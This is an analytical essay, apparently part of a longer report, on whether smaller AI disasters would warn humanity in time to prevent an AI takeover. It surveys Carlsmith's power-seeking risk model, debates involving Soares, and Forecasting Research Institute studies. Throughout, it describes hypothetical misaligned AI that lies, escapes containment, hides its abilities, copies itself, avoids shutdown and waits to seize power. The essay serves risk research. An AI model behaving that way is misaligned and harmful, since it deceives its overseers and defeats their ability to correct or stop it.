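In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) used the early months of the pandemic to consider how well institutions might heed warnings about AI. Many people hope that if AI transforms the economy over several years, the world will learn from the failures of weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all these opportunities and that most institutions had missed them. Health authorities had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the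 lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna, who described the post as fairly speculative, concluded that unless institutions improved, gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap.

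Readers replied that AI could be easier to handle than a pandemic. Governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a danger that builds over years. AI companies can also decline to release a dangerous system, whereas nobody can stop viruses from evolving. Krakovna answered that governments could have made a pandemic less likely too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. She also suspected that familiarity with AI would make people complacent, for example if household robots were common and some owners pointed out that theirs had never tried to take over.

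One of the replies, which had less to do with governments, was that the underlying causes of AI failures will stay much the same as the systems become more powerful, so lessons from weak systems will still apply. The pandemic can't test that claim, which is about AI, but it shows what happens when such a claim is false, since the experience of SARS left most countries unprepared for COVID-19.

Soares's own example of a practice run was policy on biological risks. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve this policy, and especially to seek a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or more deadly. He said that only a handful of researchers wanted this work to continue, whereas enormous economic forces push AI forward. If governments would not restrict the research after a pandemic that had killed millions, he argued,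 they would not restrict AI after a smaller AI disaster. In October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

The record since then is more mixed:

- **Money.** A $30 billion plan for pandemic preparedness dropped out of President Biden's Build Back Better programme before it became law. One of Soares's readers found signs of smaller sums, of about $0.5 billion and $2 billion.
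- **New variants.** A later review under Krakovna's post credits governments with moving faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus. Canada and the United Kingdom nonetheless brought in travel bans when Omicron was already spreading at home, although they had reason to know that this would not work.
- **Treaties.** WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.
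- **Risky research.** By spring 2025 President Trump was preparing to crack down on it, as The New Atlantis reported, so Soares's complaint that governments had done nothing is out of date.

Governments learned fastest when the new threat was nearly identical to the last one. The review's hopeful interpretation is that governments improve with practice, which small AI disasters could provide. But this practice would help least against an AI system that behaved unlike any before it.

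Another reader thought Soares had concluded too much from one case, and listed others in which governments had acted. Governments responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also fixed the Y2K bug in advance, tracked asteroids that might hit the Earth, and used the Nunn–Lugar programme to secure weapons left over from the Soviet Union. A defender of Soares replied that controlling AI is harder than anything on this list, and that governments would have to do better than they ever have.

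Even so, the list is evidence that a warning does not need a large death toll. The 2001 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and the other three efforts dealt with harm that had not yet happened. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as the attacks. The reader suggested that governments are more likely to act when harm is sudden, when it threatens the decision-makers themselves, and when advisers have a remedy and a good political story ready. A disaster could have all these features and kill very few people.

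### What a death toll leaves out

Forecasts at the 10% threshold measure the chance of a disaster that nobody could ignore, but they leave out almost everything that has served as a warning in the past. An AI disaster as deadly as COVID-19 would not count as an AI catastrophe, and neither would a near miss that killed no one and led to a treaty. To find out how likely useful warnings are, researchers have to ask about much smaller events, as some have done in later surveys.

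The disasters that reach the threshold are also a poor sample of the ones people might learn from. Unless nearly all the deaths come at once, a disaster that kills 800 million people first kills one million, then ten million, then a hundred million, and people try to stop it at every stage. If it still reaches 800 million, they must have misunderstood it, lacked the power to stop it, or run out of time, and the same problems could keep the survivors from preventing the next one. Forecasters who give AI catastrophe a high probability are therefore partly predicting that earlier warnings will fail.

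## Carlsmith's model: from costly failures to loss of human control

The tournament's participants gave separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction, without having to say how one might lead to the other. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set out a connection step by step. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. The fourth premise in his chain of six is that costly failures occur, and the fifth is that humans lose control, so we can use his estimates to calculate the probability that costly failures occur but humans keep control.

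Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. The danger is that such a system is "misaligned", meaning that a problem with its objectives leads it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of getting this far |
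|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
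| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth and fifth rows differ by 8.1 percentage points. On these numbers, 60% of the worlds with trillion-dollar failures do not end in a takeover.

Hadshar lists the chance of reaching the fourth premise, rounded to 14%, beside the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe, but the two events differ enormously in size. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a sixteenth of one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. A failure on that scale might kill few people and leave governments and laboratories working, so survivors could learn far more from it than from a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's 5% is for an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. People who lose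 power to AI may survive, so the 5% is not a forecast of extinction.

The chain gives both disasters a common cause, which the tournament's two medians could not. In the 20.8% of worlds where the first three premises hold, companies and governments are tempted to deploy systems whose objectives they can't fully see or control, and this flaw causes both the small failures and the large ones. Within those worlds, Carlsmith's numbers give a 35% chance that people avoid trillion-dollar damage, a 39% chance that the damage happens without a takeover, and a 26% chance of a takeover. The tournament's figures give a similar picture only if we assume a 20% chance that AI is dangerous in some lasting way, while Carlsmith argues for his version of that assumption.

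Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his final estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. If the whole rise came from the first three premises, humans would still keep control in 60% of the worlds with trillion-dollar failures. If it all came from the fifth premise, that premise would need a probability of at least 78%, and humans would keep control in no more than 22% of those worlds.

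### Warning shots and correction

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean an episode in which a fairly weak system lies to people, breaks out of a contained environment or obtains resources without permission, and somebody notices and stops it. This is much smaller than a trillion-dollar disaster. He thinks such episodes are likely if misalignment is a real problem, because weak systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when they will get caught. Researchers may provoke many such episodes on purpose, in settings they are confident they can control.

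These episodes come before the fourth premise. Carlsmith gives that premise a 35% chance of being false, and one of his main reasons is that people will already have seen a good number of warning shots, so trillion-dollar damage would require them to have responded badly. His final 5% estimate therefore allows for people learning from failures.

Carlsmith also thinks people might recover after much worse failures, such as deployed systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. Companies could recall products, and a frightening enough incident might lead governments to agree on bans that had seemed impossible. He points out that nuclear accidents helped turn countries like the United States away from nuclear power, and that people have held back from cloning humans.

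But he thinks it too optimistic to rely on this, even if AI improves gradually. Developers may fix the failures they can see without fixing the cause. For example, if they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at working out what their testers want, so warning shots may become rarer whether or not anyone has solved the problem. People could then conclude that earlier systems failed because they weren't intelligent enough, and that the problem is now solved.

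Competition also makes correction harder. If safe systems cost more or perform worse, careful developers lose ground to careless ones, and even a developer who knows the danger may deploy a risky system to keep up. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. An anonymous reviewer of the report thought the comparison was misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build advanced AI.

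Rapid AI progress could also prevent people from correcting problems in time, especially if AI takes over the work of improving AI and leaves people little time to learn from each failure. Deception could prevent correction even without a sudden leap in capabilities. A misaligned system might behave well for years after its release because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of getting caught. Carlsmith suggests that damage done by other misaligned systems could change that calculation. The first disaster would then both warn people and give the waiting systems an opportunity to seize power.

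### Whether the damage comes first

The fourth premise need not come true before the fifth, although their order may suggest a sequence of events. Any AI takeover would almost certainly do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so if one happened within a single week, both premises would come true in that week. In his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith accepted that basically any story of existential catastrophe implies that much damage.

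A shorter version of the argument, in an appendix to Carlsmith's report, has no separate step for damage. It moves from the difficulty of building safe systems to a catastrophic loss of human power. Carlsmith gives that last step a 20% probability and still reaches an overall estimate of about 5%. Even in the longer version, the damage need not come from a single event, because the premise concerns the combined damage from many systems. Hundreds of frauds and break-ins over twenty years could cause more than a trillion dollars in damage without any one of them frightening the public.

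Soares doubts that there will be many separate disasters of this size, because he thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. In his view, small improvements in the quality of thinking can suddenly make an AI much more powerful. An AI that has worked out 90% of a design for deadly nanomachines can't do 90% of the harm, and developers might go from a harmless system to an unstoppable one in a weekend. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out poor and improve. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took time to achieve.

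Carlsmith also described a possible separate disaster, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills 50 million people instead. That is only a sixteenth as many as an AI catastrophe would kill. Humanity regains control by turning off the internet and destroying a great many computers. Carlsmith could readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing clusters. Soares agreed that this disaster might change enough minds, but predicted that it wouldn't happen, because it would require an AI capable of doing that much harm and no more.

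The exchange had some effect on Carlsmith, who said he had been thinking about changing the fifth premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and a full takeover. A higher probability for that premise would mean that fewer scenarios with such damage end in recovery.

The six probabilities can't settle the disagreement, because the only date in the model is 2070. Like the tournament's forecasts, they are equally consistent with a separate failure before every takeover and before none. If the first three premises hold, the constant-rate model used for the tournament puts a survivable failure before about 28% of takeovers. The 60% also includes worlds where a takeover comes after 2070.

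### How other people rated the two steps

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report. The twelve reviewers whose ratings are public gave the fourth premise probabilities from 10% to 95%, and the fifth from less than 1% to 95%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to rate the premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Carlsmith's original numbers and four of the reviews.

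| | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 | Share of those worlds that stop short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 73% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 47% | 5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 13.5% | 60% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions* | 65% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| The anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 4% | 10% |

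The superforecasters thought trillion-dollar damage almost as likely as Carlsmith did, and disagreed with him mostly about what would happen next. They gave a 95% chance that AI would not take over after doing such damage, which is the best support in these ratings for the hopeful view that serious damage need not lead to takeover. That support is weaker than it looks, because multiplying their six medians gives a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe, but they said 1% when asked about the whole chain directly. If the whole difference came from the fifth premise, that the damage leads to takeover, its probability would be about 24% instead of 5%, and the chance of avoiding takeover after such damage would fall to about three-quarters.

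Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise but halved the probability for the fifth, because he expected people to fight back successfully once AI had done damage on the scale of climate change. Other AI systems would help them, and armed forces could block chip shipments or destroy data centres with missiles. He also thought societies were already far too cautious about new technology, citing the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over very rare side effects.

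Carlsmith answered that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a system that had already escaped might not need a large share of the world's chips. It could also hide, or persuade people to protect it. He expected some seizures of power to go uncorrected and persist alongside the world's other problems. Like Soares, he suspected that few systems would be frightening enough to bring about a worldwide moratorium yet too weak to win.

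Soares also objected to the method. Anyone who gives six steps middling probabilities will end up with a small number; six steps at 50% each, for example, give 1 in 64. He thinks the later steps deserve much higher probabilities, because a world where the earlier ones have happened probably has some underlying fault that makes the rest likely too. This matters most for the fifth premise, since a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage has probably already failed to act on smaller warnings. Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have several uncertain steps, and that a good version of the argument would state any underlying fault as a separate premise.

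The anonymous reviewer in the last row of the table was optimistic that warning shots would prevent the most damaging failures, and so gave the fourth premise only 10%, but thought a takeover 90% likely once such a failure had happened. These answers are consistent if the failures that still cause a trillion dollars of damage are mostly ones nobody can stop. In that case, smaller failures are the useful warnings, and a trillion-dollar failure probably comes too late to help prevent a takeover.

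## Two studies that asked whether a disaster would change the odds of extinction

Carlsmith's fifth premise gives the chance that humans lose control once AI has done enormous damage. To see whether an early disaster would make extinction less likely, we also need an estimate of the risk without such a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts of both risks in two small studies. In the first, people who disagreed sharply about AI estimated how the risk would change if AI had already done serious harm by 2030. In the second, experts suggested events that would change their minds, and superforecasters judged how much they would learn from each event.

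### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the first study, which they ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of these participants.

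Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, both sides could state their opponents' arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

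Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike Carlsmith's, this definition excludes a world where AI has taken power but billions of people still live in reasonable prosperity.

### Why the sceptics expected survivors

The organisers also asked how likely AI was, at some point before 2100, to kill within a five-year period more than 60% of the people alive. The threshold for an AI catastrophe is 10%.

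| Median forecast, by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI (end of the study) | 20% | 0.12% |
| First figure divided by the second | 1.6 | 8 |

If nearly every existential catastrophe would also pass the 60% mark, the sceptics' figures imply that a disaster of that size has about a 12% chance of being existential. The concerned group's figures imply a 63% chance, or 78% using their initial forecast of 25%.

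In percentage points the order is reversed. The concerned group's two forecasts differ by 12 points and the sceptics' by less than one, so the concerned group seems to have given a higher chance to a catastrophe short of extinction, although subtracting medians can mislead. Participants also answered a more direct question in a survey of mutually exclusive outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 5% chance that AI would cut the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The survey also split extinction into deliberate human use of AI, deliberate action by AI, and accident. The medians for these three add up to about 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.05% for the sceptics. On these rough sums, the concerned group thought extinction about three times as likely as losing more than half the population without extinction, while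 the sceptics thought it about one-twentieth as likely.

The sceptics could have been confident because they believed survivors would learn. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a successful response by society as one possible reason for this confidence, along with the difficulty of reaching remote people and the chance that mass killing would help an AI achieve some other goal. On the project's forum, a concerned participant asked the sceptics whether the difference lay in AI's capabilities or its goals.

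Most of those who replied stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One wrote that fewer conditions had to hold for 60% of people to die, and that each of those conditions was more likely. Another thought a disaster of that size was four to five times as likely as extinction, because a botched genetic change to a crop such as rice could make civilisation collapse, while extinction would need weapons that nobody has built yet. A third expected some people to have time to isolate themselves from an engineered virus. Others wrote about motives, arguing that humans might use AI to kill 60% of other humans but would be unlikely to want to kill all of them, and that a war between people and AI might stop once people gave up.

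Nobody in this exchange argued that the survivors would study the disaster and so prevent extinction. The closest argument was one sceptic's remark that people might fight back with AI systems almost as capable as the attacker. Elsewhere, sceptics gave some weight to a future in which civilisation collapses because of AI, then humanity recovers and either controls AI or does not develop it. They also expected people to react to much smaller harms, and one thought humans would try to shut AI down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. Such reactions would help to explain why the sceptics gave the 60% disaster only a 1% chance. Their ratio of eight to one, like the tournament teams' arguments, mostly reflects how hard it is to kill the last survivors, so it is not much evidence for warning shots.

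The concerned participant who had asked the question suspected, much like Kokotajlo, that an AI able to kill 60% of people would wait until it could kill everyone. One sceptic thought a more powerful AI would have less need to exterminate anyone. If either is right, an AI is less likely to try to kill everyone and fail, which is the disaster from which survivors would learn most about such an AI.

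The two sides also expected change on very different timescales. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave probabilities of 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods. If the sceptics are right about the timing, people will have centuries to learn from smaller disasters, and a forecast that stops at 2100 covers very little of that learning.

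### The warning-shot questions

Two of the study's other questions were about disasters small enough to leave governments and laboratories intact. For one of these, "Warning shot", participants estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI system would kill over 10,000 people or do over $10 billion of damage (at 2023 prices) within three days.

"Escalating warning shots" required two events, or two series of related events, by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to come within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage within three days. Two computer failures that killed nobody could have met this definition if they did enough damage, although Rosenberg and colleagues sometimes describe it as AI killing large and growing numbers of people.

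Participants answered both questions as "flash" forecasts, spending about ten minutes on each. The organisers then chose the second question for a longer round, in which they spent about an hour on each question.

| | Chance of the event by 2030 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (ten minutes), concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| Warning shot (ten minutes), sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
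| Escalating (ten minutes), concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating (ten minutes), sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating (one hour), concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Escalating (one hour), sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The organisers calculated the figures in the last column from each participant's forecasts of the overall chance of existential catastrophe, the chance of the event, and the chance of catastrophe if the event happened. They could do this because the overall chance is the average of the chances with and without the event, weighted by how likely the event is. For example, a participant who gave 25% overall, 17% for the event and 32% if it happened implied a chance of (25% − 0.17 × 32%) / 0.83, or about 24%, if it didn't. The table shows 22% because it gives the median of these individual results.

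When an unlikely event doesn't happen, the forecast can't change much, so the "if not" figures all stay close to the overall estimates. Any mistake in the other three numbers also affects them. Across all the study's questions, six of the 647 sets of answers were still contradictory after the organisers asked for corrections, because they implied a probability below zero. The organisers dropped these, along with seven that implied a probability of 0% or 100%.

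We can also use the table to estimate roughly how often a disaster of this size would precede an existential catastrophe. If we treat each row as one forecaster, the concerned forecaster gives a 5.4% chance of both a warning shot by 2030 and an existential catastrophe (17% of 32%), and an 18.3% chance of an existential catastrophe without a warning shot by then (83% of 22%). So about 23% of the existential catastrophes would follow a warning shot, compared with 7% for the sceptics. With the hour-long forecasts for escalating disasters, the share is about 4% for the concerned group and 3% for the sceptics. These shares leave out warnings after 2030, so the figures for the whole century would be higher. The shares also include cases where the "warning" is the start of the catastrophe itself.

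### Why one answer reversed

After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the probability of existential catastrophe at 37% if two escalating disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the longer round, the figures were 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't, so the disasters now implied a lower risk.

The question's wording did not change between the two rounds, but the organisers added clarifications to the longer version in May. They said AI must have acted on its own or made possible a harm that would not otherwise have happened. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could have happened without them, but a terrorist attack with a much deadlier AI-designed bioweapon would. More than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree on the cause. Six days later the organisers added that damage meant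 economic damage, and that a fall in a company's market value was not enough.

These changes could have pushed the forecasts either way. They ruled out the mildest cases, so the remaining ones were more alarming on average. But a participant who had imagined an AI turning on people might now have thought of terrorists using AI, whose attack would reveal less about the motives of AI itself. The clarifications, as well as the extra time, may therefore have contributed to the reversal.

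The reversal may also be partly chance. In the longer round, one concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe after escalating disasters at 90%, and another put it at 6%. With 11 people and answers this far apart, a few changes of mind can move the median a long way. Some people also skipped flash questions, so the two medians may not come from the same group. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a sign that conditional forecasts like these are not robust. An hour's thought is a reason to prefer the later answers, but there is little evidence on how accurate people are at this kind of forecast, however long they think.

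The sceptics' forecast moved in the opposite direction. After an hour's thought, they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.3% if the two disasters happened, thirteen times their usual figure. They had tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Two disasters in a row, the second larger, would suggest that they were wrong about both. The question is therefore a poor test of whether warnings help, because the second disaster is evidence that people failed to act on the first.

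### What a disaster reveals and what it causes

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants could have understood these questions in two ways. They might have estimated how much a disaster would itself raise or lower the risk, with everything else held fixed. Or they might have considered what sort of world they were probably living in if the disaster had happened. The organisers concluded from the discussions that most participants had done the second. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether participants thought any of the events would be good or bad in themselves.

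A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose AI is dangerous in 30% of possible worlds and safe in the rest. An early disaster strikes 40% of the dangerous worlds and 5% of the safe ones. Extinction happens only in dangerous worlds, where its chance is 50% without an early disaster and 25% with one, because the disaster frightens people into action.

| Share of all worlds | Early disaster | No early disaster |
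|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 12% | 18% |
| AI is safe | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| Extinction follows | 3% | 9% |
| Chance of extinction within the column | 19% | 11% |

Extinction follows 19% of the disasters (3 out of 15.5) and 11% of the cases without one (9 out of 84.5), even though disasters make extinction less likely. Each disaster in a dangerous world halves the risk, which lowers the overall chance of extinction from 15% to 12%. Extinction is still more common after disasters because they mostly happen in worlds that were already dangerous. The chance that a world is dangerous is 30% overall, but 77% if a disaster strikes. Without any response, extinction would follow 39% of disasters, and the response reduces this to 19%.

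The same forecasts are possible if people learn nothing from disasters. Suppose 24% of worlds are dangerous, disasters strike 25% of those and 12.5% of the safe ones, and extinction has a 50% chance in every dangerous world, whether or not a disaster came first. An early disaster again has a 15.5% chance, and extinction again follows 19% of disasters and 11% of the other cases. Someone who believed this would answer every question in the study's warning-shot rounds the same way as someone who believed the first story, even though only the second person thinks that disasters halve the danger.

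The example may also help to explain why the two sides moved in opposite directions in the longer round. If 90% of worlds are dangerous and everything else in the first story stays the same, people learn very little from a disaster, because they were already almost sure of the danger. Its main effect is to make them act. Extinction follows in 25% of cases with a disaster and 43% of cases without one. Some of the concerned participants may have reasoned like this, while sceptics, who had more to learn about the danger, may have taken the disaster mainly as evidence that AI is dangerous.

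Participants' comments on a related question show this kind of reasoning. The organisers asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 35% to 45%, because such a result would mean that powerful AI was arriving sooner. Another would be somewhat less worried, because it would show that the testers were good enough to catch the behaviour. A third thought the result would both hasten the danger and make an adequate policy response more likely, and could not say which effect would be larger.

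The most extreme answer came from a concerned participant who would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 3%. This participant thought that a dangerous system would probably hide its abilities or succeed in using them, so a system that openly showed it could escape was probably well-meaning.

One sceptic considered a smaller incident, in which an AI asked to book a restaurant table instead tried to copy itself and gather resources. The sceptic wrote that a warning shot like this "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". But the sceptic also thought that real physical harm would be a sign that the expected safeguards weren't working, and that harm that continued or grew would be more worrying still.

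### How people react to a response

GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and during the study the participants also saw politicians and the public take AI risk more seriously. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe, and three of those six cited policy or public attention as the reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, and another from 25% to 20%. The third went from 21% to 18%, simply because they had thought harder about what regulation might achieve.

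Yet when the organisers asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected to change their forecasts very little. The median concerned participant, for example, would not have changed the forecast at all if the United States required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two kinds of answer seem inconsistent. These participants may have given more weight to general alarm than to any single law. People may also be bad at predicting what will reassure them, in which case their forecasts for worlds with a disaster may leave out much of the effect of the response.

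This change in the political mood happened without an AI disaster. A new product and a series of public statements led one participant to halve their estimate.

### Whether a disaster would persuade the sceptics

People often hope for a warning shot because they think it would win over those who doubt the danger. The sceptics in this study said that demonstrations of harm would move them more than theory. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study suggested that the two camps differ partly because sceptics can point to history, in which nobody has ever built a technology that could kill everyone, while worried people need a long argument for why the future will be different. An AI disaster would become part of the history that sceptics point to.

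But the forecasts suggest that the sceptics would not change their views much. If AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, their median forecast would rise to 1.3%, still far below the concerned group's 17%. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would narrow the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant, on average, once both knew the answer. For the typical pair, learning whether a single warning shot had happened would reduce the disagreement by 1.6%. Learning the answer to the longer version of the escalating question would increase it by 0.9%.

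Action may not require agreement about the probability. One of the sceptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". For someone with that view, the case for action does not depend on a disaster happening first.

### Measuring how informative an event would be

In the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) let experts choose the events. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of AI extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this estimate a good deal and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of those chances depended on an earlier event in the same tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with clear resolution rules, and eight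 superforecasters gave probabilities for the events and for extinction with and without each one.

The researchers then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far the answer would move a forecaster on average. An event that would transform somebody's view scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. In both studies, the formula for an event C and an outcome U, here existential catastrophe or extinction, is

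VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is zero if the answer leaves the forecast where it was, and grows as the forecast moves. The researchers divide the result by the largest value possible, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether U will happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. She also sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, her value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. A perfect oracle would give someone at 20% a value of 0.217, so learning the answer to this question would give her about 2% of the maximum.

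The warning-shot questions in the first study scored poorly by this measure. Learning whether a single warning shot had happened by 2030 was worth 0.41% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 0.01% to the median sceptic. The sceptics' figure is low mainly because they were nearly sure the event would not happen, so they would learn almost nothing if it didn't.

A disaster can have a low score even if the response to it prevents many extinctions. In the first made-up example, suppose the response cut the risk of extinction in a dangerous world from 50% to just under 14%, instead of to 25%. The chance of extinction would then be about 11% with or without a disaster, so the value of information would be zero. A disaster would be evidence that the world is dangerous, but the response would lower the risk by exactly as much as that evidence raised it. The response would still prevent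 nearly three-quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise have followed disasters.

### The questions that scored highest

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than any of the 10. Those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

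| Question | Average share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| "Administrative disempowerment" by AI, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |
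| Best of the popular questions, on whether a project to align superintelligent AI succeeds | 0.28% |

The top question combines a disaster with a failure to respond to it. If AI killed a great many people and governments did nothing useful, a forecaster would learn both that AI was dangerous and that a warning had not worked. The score therefore doesn't show how informative the deaths would be on their own, or whether extinction would be more or less likely after a disaster that people handled well. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the deaths never happened or that they did and the response was good.

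Still, it is informative that this combination ranked first. Experts proposed the events, but superforecasters, who were fairly sceptical about AI risk, scored them. Like the sceptics in the first study, they seem to have expected people to respond to danger, and would have learned most from seeing people fail to do so.

The runner-up, administrative disempowerment, need not involve any deaths. It means that AI systems in some country shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life. They might freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year, keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of people for at least three months. Limits on people's movement, or on their access to housing and jobs, could also count. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if something like this happened by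 2030.

A government could do most of these things on purpose, with AI as its tool. If a dictator used AI to keep opponents from voting, we would learn a good deal about the dictator, and perhaps about how readily people hand power to machines, but much less about whether AI would seize power for itself. As with the $1 billion computer failure, the forecast depends on which event a person imagines. Rosenberg and colleagues note that, on their own questions, people who expect AI to be dangerous may think of the worst event that fits the definition, while those who expect it to be safe may think of one that only just fits. The two groups can then appear to disagree about what an event would mean when they are picturing different events.

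The scores are also uncertain. Each is an average over at most eight superforecasters, so one person with an unusual view could raise it considerably, and some of the forecasts were made very quickly. In the first study, Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings by repeatedly drawing 11 participants at random, allowing repeats. A few of the top questions kept their places, but the order of many others was largely due to chance. The two studies' scores also aren't directly comparable, since one reports medians and the other averages.

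In a better test, forecasters would estimate the chance of extinction after a large AI disaster with a strong response, after the same disaster with a weak response, and without any disaster. They would also estimate how likely a strong response was. Even then, a strong response might partly reflect how frightening the disaster had been. To isolate the benefit of the response, forecasters would need to estimate the risk after one particular disaster, described in enough detail that everyone had the same event in mind, and vary only the response.

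## Forecasts of smaller AI disasters, 2024 to 2026

The warning-shot forecasts in the adversarial collaboration came from only 22 people. Several other groups have since estimated the chance of AI disasters that would leave nearly everyone alive.

### The 2026 expert panel

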